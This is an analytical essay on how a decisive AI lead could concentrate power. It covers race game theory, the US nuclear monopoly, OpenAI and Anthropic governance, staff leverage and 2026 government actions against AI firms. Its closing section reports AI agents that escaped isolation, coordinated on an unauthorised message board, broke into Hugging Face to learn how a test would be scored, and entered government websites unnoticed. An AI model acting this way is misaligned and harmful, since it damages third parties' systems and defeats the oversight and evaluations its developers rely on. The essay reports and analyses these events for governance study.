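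Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions behind calls for the United States to race to superintelligence. One is that the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and the other is that governments know this and act rationally to survive. If both are true, they argue, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack before it was finished. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it, if that country lost control. If the country kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have enough power to end its democracy.

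They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather that nobody raced than win the race itself. Many people assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather win. These invented payoffs show the difference:

| A government's choice | Payoff if the other holds back | Payoff if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 1 |
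| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the other government does. In the trust dilemma, a government that thinks the other will hold back with probability $p$ expects a payoff of $4p$ if it holds back too and $2p+1$ if it races, so it should hold back if $p$ is above one half. Inspections that made cheating visible might be enough to raise $p$ above that level.

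So the argument depends on whether winning alone is worth 3 or 5. Leaders may think it is worth 5 if they are confident that they can control superintelligence and finish before anyone attacks. A company's leaders have a further reason to think so, because the chief executive who ended up in charge might not mind the concentration of power inside the winning country. Katzke and Futerman count that concentration as a harm, as it is for most of the country's citizens. Their argument therefore works better as advice to governments than as a prediction of what companies will do. It would be particularly foolish for a government to race if nobody else was racing yet, and Rendall and colleagues thought in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

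### Promising not to use a lead

A country that was going to lead anyway could try to convince others that it wouldn't use its lead to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this and describes the main difficulties. The promise would have to hold even once the United States was far stronger, when a penalty that looks large today might be trivial. Its leaders might also be replaced, or might change their minds once they could dominate everyone. An aggressive government could also make the same promises as a peaceful one, then break them once it was strong enough.

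Public promises give limited protection against this. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, and other countries might be too weak to do so. Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make an attack difficult or impossible. These would be more convincing than promises because they wouldn't depend on anyone's continued goodwill, but the strongest ones need technology that doesn't exist yet.

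But even partial reassurance could make a rival less likely to attack. Suppose China's leaders think there is a 50% chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50% chance that it would then use it to destroy them. By their estimates, they face a 12.5% risk of being destroyed, which might be high enough for them to consider a preventive attack. If American restraint lowered the last estimate to 10% and left the others unchanged, the risk would fall to 2.5%. Patell and Guest think modest measures could be worthwhile for this reason.

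A company couldn't provide this reassurance alone. Research shows that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. Foreign governments might likewise trust an American company's promises no more than they trust the US government's.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. During that time, the US government tried to keep the technology from other countries, offered to give up its monopoly on certain conditions, and heard proposals to use force. The period is therefore unusually good evidence of how the leader in a technology acts towards rivals.

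Before World War II ended, the United States and Britain set out to buy up the world's uranium to keep it from rivals. In 1946 Congress restricted the sharing of nuclear information, even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Neither measure worked for long. Soviet spies had already copied much of the design, the Soviet Union found its own uranium, and Britain tested a bomb in 1952.

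In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and all existing ones destroyed before any agreement on inspection, and it insisted on keeping its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

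Each side had asked the other to give up its main protection first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have had to destroy theirs without knowing whether anyone else was building them. Stalin might have rejected any plan, but the American offer, though generous, also required the United States to give up nothing until everyone else had complied.

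Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly on atomic weapons while it lasted. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control.

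President Truman rejected preventive war, calling it "the weapon of dictators" in a 1950 broadcast. Such a war against the Soviet Union would also have been very hard to win. The United States had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. In early 1947 none of them was assembled, and a year later only about thirty aircraft could carry them. The armed forces had shrunk from 12 million people to about 1.5 million. A military committee concluded in May 1949 that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe. American leaders also thought they had more time. Weeks before the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for it.

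This history is evidence against the strongest version of premise 3, that organisations able to dominate others tend to do so. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb, even though the Soviet Union was hostile and building its own, and respected people were calling for an attack. It still didn't attack in 1950, when it had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had about five. But it readily used denial, even against a close ally, and refused to give up its advantage first. An AI developer that behaved the same way would hoard chips and secrets but not use sabotage or force.

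American restraint during the nuclear monopoly is much weaker evidence about what a leader would do if an attack were easy and carried little risk. Truman had both moral and military reasons not to attack, so nobody can tell whether the moral ones would have been enough. NSC 68, a secret government paper of 1950, gave both kinds of reason for rejecting a preventive war. The small stockpile of atomic bombs suggests that the monopoly was never a decisive strategic advantage, since an attack would probably have left the Soviet army in control of most of Europe. Truman also needed Congress, the armed forces and the voters to support a war. The head of a company with obedient AI and a decisive lead would have fewer people to persuade and less to fear from rivals.

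### Telling safety from self-interest

Restrictions on rivals usually have both a safety reason and a selfish one, and the people behind them may not know which matters more. Useful questions are whether a restriction binds the people who wrote it, who enforces it, whether it ends, and whether a less restrictive one would do. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would restrict the countries that signed it as well as everyone else. It would allow limited airstrikes as a last resort, which sounds far more aggressive than a contract clause, but any force would have to stop once the threat was gone.

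The ban on using Claude to train competing models is a poor safety rule. Anthropic distils its own models freely, though it must respect similar bans in other companies' terms. It also decides who has broken the rule and cuts them off itself, and the ban has no end date. A less restrictive rule would let competitors train on Claude's answers if they kept equivalent safeguards and allowed an outsider to check, which would deal with most of the danger Anthropic describes. Anthropic's refusal to serve companies controlled from China is easier to defend on security grounds, because it would be much harder to check what those companies did with the results. As a commercial rule, the training ban needs no safety justification, since few businesses would help a competitor copy their main product.

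The chip restrictions do better on enforcement because government officials apply them, Nvidia and others lobby against them, and Congress can change them. Anthropic therefore can't use them against whichever competitor it likes. But they don't bind the American developers who support them, who can still buy as many chips as they can afford. The limits that some of those developers' leaders proposed in 2026 would apply to their own companies. The restrictions also have no clear end, because their supporters haven't said what China would have to do to get the chips. Governments could try something milder, such as selling chips that report their location and inspecting the data centres that use them. Hendrycks and Khoja think both methods are promising, but the inspections would need China's consent. If China refused, the security case for withholding the chips would be stronger.

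## Checks inside the company

Premise 4 is that today's checks would not restrain a developer with a decisive lead. People inside the company could act earliest, since they may learn what an unreleased model can do months before any rival or official does. A few of them have a legal right to dismiss the chief executive, and the rest can refuse to work or tell outsiders what they know.

### Who can remove whom

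In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. The directors usually have other jobs, and they rely on the chief executive for most of what they know about the company.

A non-profit has no owners, so its directors usually choose their own successors. It can control a business by appointing the business's board. If the non-profit's directors misuse its charitable assets, a state attorney general can take them to court.

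Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and courts accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it. So the law allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but hardly ever forces them to.

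Anthropic also has an independent trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company but can elect most of its directors.

| | Main legal power | Who chooses its members | What it could still do if AI did the staff's work and the company needed no outside money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Dismiss the chief executive | Shareholders, a non-profit or a trust | The same, if the company's AI and computers accept its orders |
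| Controlling non-profit | Replace the business's board | Usually its own directors | The same, with help from a court if the old board refuses to go |
| Public benefit status | Let directors accept lower profits | Nobody, since it is a duty and not a body | Protect cautious directors from lawsuits |
| Independent trust | Elect and remove most directors | Its own trustees | The same as a controlling non-profit |

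These rights would remain if AI replaced the staff, but somebody has to carry out the orders. If a board dismisses a chief executive who refuses to leave, guards cancel the executive's pass, engineers close the accounts, and the bank stops accepting the executive's signature. In an automated company, AI would do the work of the guards and engineers. A board whose orders the AI obeyed would be more secure than any board today, because the staff couldn't revolt against it. If the AI obeyed the chief executive, the board would need banks, courts and police to enforce its decision, and they might not be strong enough. AI trained to refuse to help with power grabs might support whoever had the law on their side.

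### Sutskever and Brockman's warning

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that OpenAI's founders argued about who should control the technology before they had built anything powerful. In June 2015, Sam Altman proposed that five people, including himself and Elon Musk, decide how to use it whenever its best use wasn't obvious, and Musk replied, "Agree on all". Yet in 2016 Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI to keep AI's power from being "controlled by any one company or person".

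By 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised they would need billions of dollars, and they began planning a for-profit company. Musk wanted to run it. He wrote in an email that September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He would appoint four directors, and Altman and two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, would get three seats. The board would then grow to perhaps 16, leaving Musk with a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. However, each new member would need approval from all but one of the existing directors. Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked the growth that was supposed to reduce his control, and the same rule protected them from removal.

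On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that this structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. They acknowledged that Musk had said he didn't want such control, but feared he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary" once the company made real progress. They also rejected his argument that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because a company on track to AGI would matter much more than any individual in it.

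Musk answered nine minutes later. He told them to leave or continue with the non-profit, and said discussions were over. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, since otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup".

OpenAI (2024) published this exchange while Musk was suing it, so the selection favours OpenAI. Even so, the email criticises Altman. Sutskever and Brockman told him that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgment and didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive. They admitted that the prospect of getting rich had kept them from objecting to Musk's terms earlier.

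Musk says he wanted a charity and his co-founders secretly wanted a business. His lawyers quoted private notes in which Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the notes. It argues that Musk had agreed to a for-profit and that nobody lied to him, because nobody accepted his terms. The longer extracts show Musk discussing a for-profit, but also include Brockman's line "the true answer is that we want him out". Sutskever and Brockman had a selfish reason to resist Musk as well as a principled one.

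Musk needed the two of them, and they refused before signing anything, so he did not get control. A warning about what he might do later would have had much less effect once he had four directors whom nobody could remove.

### The board that lost

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six board members, including Sutskever, made the decision; the other two were Altman and Brockman. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left.

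The board had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and his departure put that deal at risk. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, owned the computers that OpenAI ran on, and had a licence to much of its technology, so it could have rebuilt a large part of OpenAI with the staff who left. The directors could have kept their seats, but the company would have had almost no employees.

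The directors also explained their decision badly, so staff had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details. Sutskever himself signed the letter demanding that the board resign. A law firm's review later found that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. The staff may therefore have been right, but the board still couldn't enforce a decision it had the authority to make.

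In 2017 Musk said that the staff's greatest power was their ability to leave. This proved true in 2023, though the staff used that power to get Altman reinstated as chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman had been talking about a later stage, which OpenAI had not yet reached, when the company would no longer need particular people. If AI had been doing most of the research, the threat to resign would have carried much less weight, and the outcome might have depended on whether Altman or the board could give the AI its instructions.

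### From a cap on profits to a stake in the company

OpenAI's non-profit set up the for-profit business in March 2019. Returns were capped, at 100 times the investment for the first investors, and anything beyond the caps would go to the non-profit. Few investors would object to a cap that let them turn $10 million into $1 billion. It was meant for the case where OpenAI became so dominant that even an ordinary share of its profits would be an enormous amount of money.

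In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The reorganisation was completed in October and removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft got about 27%, and staff and other investors got the rest.

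The table compares the two arrangements on the invented assumption that the caps would have let investors and staff take $1 trillion in total.

| Total value OpenAI produces for its owners | Non-profit's share under the cap | Non-profit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
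| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The change makes the non-profit better off if OpenAI is an ordinary success and much worse off if it comes to dominate the economy. The non-profit also got the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, but new share issues could dilute its 26% stake. In effect, it traded most of its claim on an extreme windfall for a large and fairly certain fortune. That may well help its charitable work, but it weakens a protection designed for when one company has a decisive lead.

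OpenAI's foundation kept the right to appoint and remove every director of the business. On safety questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee can stop the release of a model, though this would matter less if the company wanted to use the model only internally. A bigger weakness was that the two boards had almost the same members in October 2025, including Altman, so the foundation's power to replace directors could do little to check the company.

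In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had brought his claims against OpenAI too late, so the trial did not settle whether its leaders had betrayed the charity he helped fund. Time limits on lawsuits are reasonable in general, but OpenAI's shift from a pure charity to a business with uncapped returns took six years, and it was never obvious which step a plaintiff should have challenged. Musk was also an awkward person to defend the charity's interests, because he ran a competing AI company.

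### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Several of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and they chose a structure meant to protect the company's mission from investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the structure's two centres of power. The company filed the document in October and began selling shares to the public on 19 November.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a single share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. An entity owned by the seven co-founders has another single share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share entitles its holder to any profit. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9% of those votes, however many shares they buy.

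The founders therefore need to own very little of Anthropic to control those votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes Dario Amodei's stake as one of the smallest for a founder and chief executive in recent decades. Figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, imply that the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and 50.1% of the votes.

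If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the entity has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. When only three are left, two of them could apparently control the share. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that after the founders' share disappears, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Without the trust, outsiders would then need at least two elections to replace most of the board.

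Anthropic's trust has no expiry date. Its trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees get their own class of shares for this sort of purpose, and those shares carry votes on only a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) called these tie-breaker votes.

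Employee votes seem to be a sensible safeguard while Anthropic has thousands of employees, but they could become a weak one if AI eventually does most of the work. If only current employees can vote, a few dozen people whom the founders chose to keep might then hold all the votes. That would make it much easier for the founders to overrule the trust, without any change to the rules.

The trust can also lack a majority on the board when one of its seats is empty. When loops wrote in early October, the trust had filled only three of its four seats, and the other three directors included Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. In a tie, the chief executive had the deciding vote. The trust could have gained a majority by filling its fourth seat, which had been empty since May.

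Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms the company hadn't disclosed. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management and act mainly by choosing directors. The company must tell them in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Using such a model internally isn't a transfer, so they might not hear about a decision to do so, which is the one that matters most here. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Its members in October were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former head of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

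The best argument for shielding a developer from shareholders is that it may need to give up a lot of money for safety. Shareholders who could vote out the board might stop it from delaying a model, and in 2023 OpenAI's investors sided with the chief executive against a board that claimed to be protecting the mission. Founder control doesn't seem to put investors off. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that American technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with one class trailed theirs by 2.4 points. The difference probably reflects which founders can demand control more than the effects of control, since investors accept worse terms from companies they badly want to own.

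The argument against this structure is that the founders need restraining too. Shareholders care mostly about money, but they don't answer to the chief executive. The structure removes their vote and leaves the job of restraining the founders to trustees who choose one another. Shareholders can still sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. In a listed company, suing requires shares worth at least $2 million or 2% of the total, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported, $2 million would be a little over a millionth of Anthropic.

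Investors can also refuse to provide more money, which still mattered in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and took in more than it spent in the first half of the year. But it had committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power, six times its cash. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected it to burn billions of dollars in its first years on the market. If its income ever covers those bills, investors will lose this leverage as well as their votes.

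### Quitting, petitioning and speaking out

Employees have sometimes forced a company to change course. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. But other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

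Quitting has had more mixed results at OpenAI. The people who left to found Anthropic in 2021 built one of its strongest competitors, which may have sped up the race. Sutskever left in May 2024 together with Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with him, and Leike publicly accused the company of neglecting safety. OpenAI disbanded the team and carried on. Losing a few respected people hurts a company far less than the threat it faced in 2023, when 700 of 770 employees said they might go. Those employees had a financial interest in Altman's return and were loyal to him. It is hard to get that many people to threaten to quit for a cause that might lower the value of their shares.

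In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Because they worked for competitors, they could ask for something that no company would want to do alone. But they addressed the government and didn't threaten to stop working. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company would accept outside evaluators on its premises unilaterally, but that its other ideas for pacing AI are conditional on the rest of the industry. The letter may have helped to make such ideas respectable, but it isn't evidence that staff could impose them on an unwilling employer.

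Employees' leverage from being able to walk out will also shrink with automation. If people do all of a company's research and 90% of them walk out, research falls by about 90%. If AI does 95% of the research and people do the rest separately, the same walkout reduces research by only 4.5%. In practice people and AI don't work separately, and at Anthropic in August 2026 AI did none of the research fully autonomously, so a mass walkout would still have brought it close to a halt. Employees who want binding limits on their company therefore have much more bargaining power now than they will later.

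A single employee can still do a lot by revealing a secret, and companies have tried to prevent that. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo, the forecaster who wrote about soft takeoff, refused to sign when he left. After journalists exposed the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them.

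A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives some protection to whistleblowers at frontier developers. It forbids companies to punish employees responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. The law defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths and property damage. An engineer who discovered a secret loyalty in a model might be protected for reporting it if the loyalty could lead to an attack. The law probably wouldn't protect an engineer who reported that the chief executive was using unmonitored access to the best model to plan a lobbying campaign, because that wouldn't meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk and might not even be illegal.

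Whistleblowing also requires a person who knows about the wrongdoing, and a company that had automated its research might not have one. Making sure that someone knows enough to report it is harder than protecting the people who do.

### Why some of these checks worked

The people who won these disputes could all withhold something their opponents needed. Sutskever and Brockman kept Musk from controlling OpenAI because he couldn't build it without them. In 2023, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft beat its board, despite the board's better legal position, because the staff had the skills and Microsoft had the computers. Voting rights alone therefore aren't enough to judge Anthropic's trust, since no public dispute has yet shown whether staff and suppliers would follow the trustees or the founders.

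This record supports premise 4 for a chief executive whom staff and investors like, but less strongly for one they distrust. Employees who united to save Altman might also unite against a leader who was trying to seize power, but only if the attempt were visible and came while the company still needed them.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the exception. They had no skills or computers to withhold, yet OpenAI dropped its plan to free the business from the non-profit's control after talking to them. They could have sued to block the reorganisation, and OpenAI had to assume it would have to obey the court.

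## Governments as a check and as holders of the same power

A government can make a company back down without owning its shares or winning over its staff, as California and Delaware did with OpenAI. A developer with a decisive lead would be harder to stop, because officials would have to know what its models could do, act before the lead grew much larger, and avoid depending on the company.

### What a state can do to a developer

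| Power | What officials need to know | How long it takes | Who has to be independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislate | Which conduct is dangerous | Months to years | Lawmakers, whom developers lobby |
| License | What each model can do before its release | Days to months per model, once a law exists | Inspectors, who may want jobs at the companies |
| Sue | What the company did, with evidence | Usually years | Prosecutors and judges |
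| Buy, or refuse to buy | What each supplier offers | Days to refuse, months to replace | Agencies that use the AI, which need another supplier |
| Restrict exports | Who uses the model, and for what | Days | Officials who take orders from the president |
| Requisition | What the company could supply | Days to weeks | Courts that can judge whether the need is real |
| Nationalise | How to run the company | Days to seize it, months to run it well | Courts, and staff who could refuse to work |

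In the United States, the president and his officials hold most of the powers that can be used quickly, while Congress and the courts take longer to act. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it did in November 2026, it would advance as much during a two-year lawsuit as it would in 20 years at the earlier pace, so restraining a developer would fall mostly to one person, the president.

The Supreme Court has stopped a president from seizing companies. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled 55 days later that he had no authority to do so, and he returned them. A similar ruling would be less effective if the government seized an AI company, because the government could copy the model within the first hour and still have the copy after returning the company.

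James Madison wrote in 1788 that a constitution must first "enable the government to control the governed" and then "oblige it to control itself". AI makes the second task harder because an official who can demand a developer's best model can then use it, whereas closing an unsafe factory doesn't give an inspector the use of it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it, and prefers that developers share new models with government testers voluntarily. But a developer that wants to misuse its lead won't volunteer, so governments need some power to compel sharing, even though nonplus attributes more than half the risk of extreme concentration to routes that involve a head of government.

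### Two models withdrawn in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattacks, and had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were good enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order ruled out a compulsory licence. According to Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress.

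The framework's 30-day period leads up to a planned release. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would have no planned release, so the framework wouldn't call for it to show the model to anyone.

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a secret letter ordering it to deny foreigners access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly check each user's nationality. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the order's legal basis. Export rules let Commerce tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence. But the rule Commerce cited covers military intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, while the letter applied to almost every foreigner, even those living in the United States on temporary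 visas.

It is also doubtful that letting a model answer a customer's question counts as exporting the model. The customer never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service that its export rules don't cover. Commerce could argue that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the rules exempt finished software from the ban on releasing technology to foreigners within the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

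Anthropic obeyed, and a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Access returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order and before any court had ruled on it. The executive branch had checked a developer within a day, under a law that may not have allowed it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* concludes that the United States has no clear public process for restricting a private company's model.

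This is good evidence that governments can act quickly enough to restrain AI companies. But the order did not address the risk of one developer gaining a decisive lead. It applied to foreigners, so Anthropic's American staff could apparently go on using both models. Withdrawing a model from customers leaves its developer as the only user, which is how a dangerous lead might begin. Anthropic also needed customers, investors and chips, which gave it good reasons to comply that a developer with a decisive lead might not have.

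The administration soon intervened again. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). After an earlier intervention over Mythos, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House, whose main leverage was the threat of a worse relationship. It quoted Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

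Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that the government hadn't hired the experts it needed. PYMNTS quotes him calling the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but kept it secret. Secrecy may keep useful details from hackers, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether officials approve models because they are safe or because the developer has been friendly.

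### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In their dispute, Anthropic was trying to limit what the Pentagon could do with its model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under contracts that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

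On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or force it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put national defence first. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even for unrelated work.

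Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied the company a fair hearing, and misused a procurement law. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic right after declaring it a threat.

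The other case, under a broader 2018 law on supply chain security, went to a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", which they weighed against interfering with military purchases during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

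The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, whatever its motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports her view that the law targets sabotage and deception and wasn't meant for a company that openly enforces limits its customer dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to whatever Hegseth demanded or risk the same label.

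If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work on them, but it can't make contractors stop all business with Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The ruling was still in force in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

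Both sides raised a valid concern about power. An army that relies on one company's AI depends on that company's goodwill, and the majority was right that a promise not to install a remote switch doesn't change this. A developer that wanted influence over the state could get it through the next update. But the government used its power to remove two limits that protected citizens from the state. Lin protected Anthropic from the broadest punishment about a month after it began, but a smaller company might have given in during the first week.

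### A promise at the White House

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump also signed. The companies promised internal controls on their models' abilities and behaviour, staff with the authority to stop models from hacking into other systems, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee at each company to read the audit reports.

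No law backed the commitment. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no means of enforcing it. Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the industry. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws".

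*The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that no public authority receives the audits. They go to the boards, so an auditor who discovered that a chief executive was misusing an unreleased model might have to report it to a board that included that executive. The audits could still be useful later, because a court or Congress could demand to see them. A company that had paid for an audit that warned it of a problem would then find it hard to claim it didn't know.

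### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI would score the test.

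Other break-ins came to light more slowly. Görgen reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission earlier in the year, and that OpenAI hadn't noticed. Transluce, an independent research lab, discovered the break-ins. In June, another agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A government that doesn't know an AI has entered its own computers will have trouble knowing what the AI's developer does in private.

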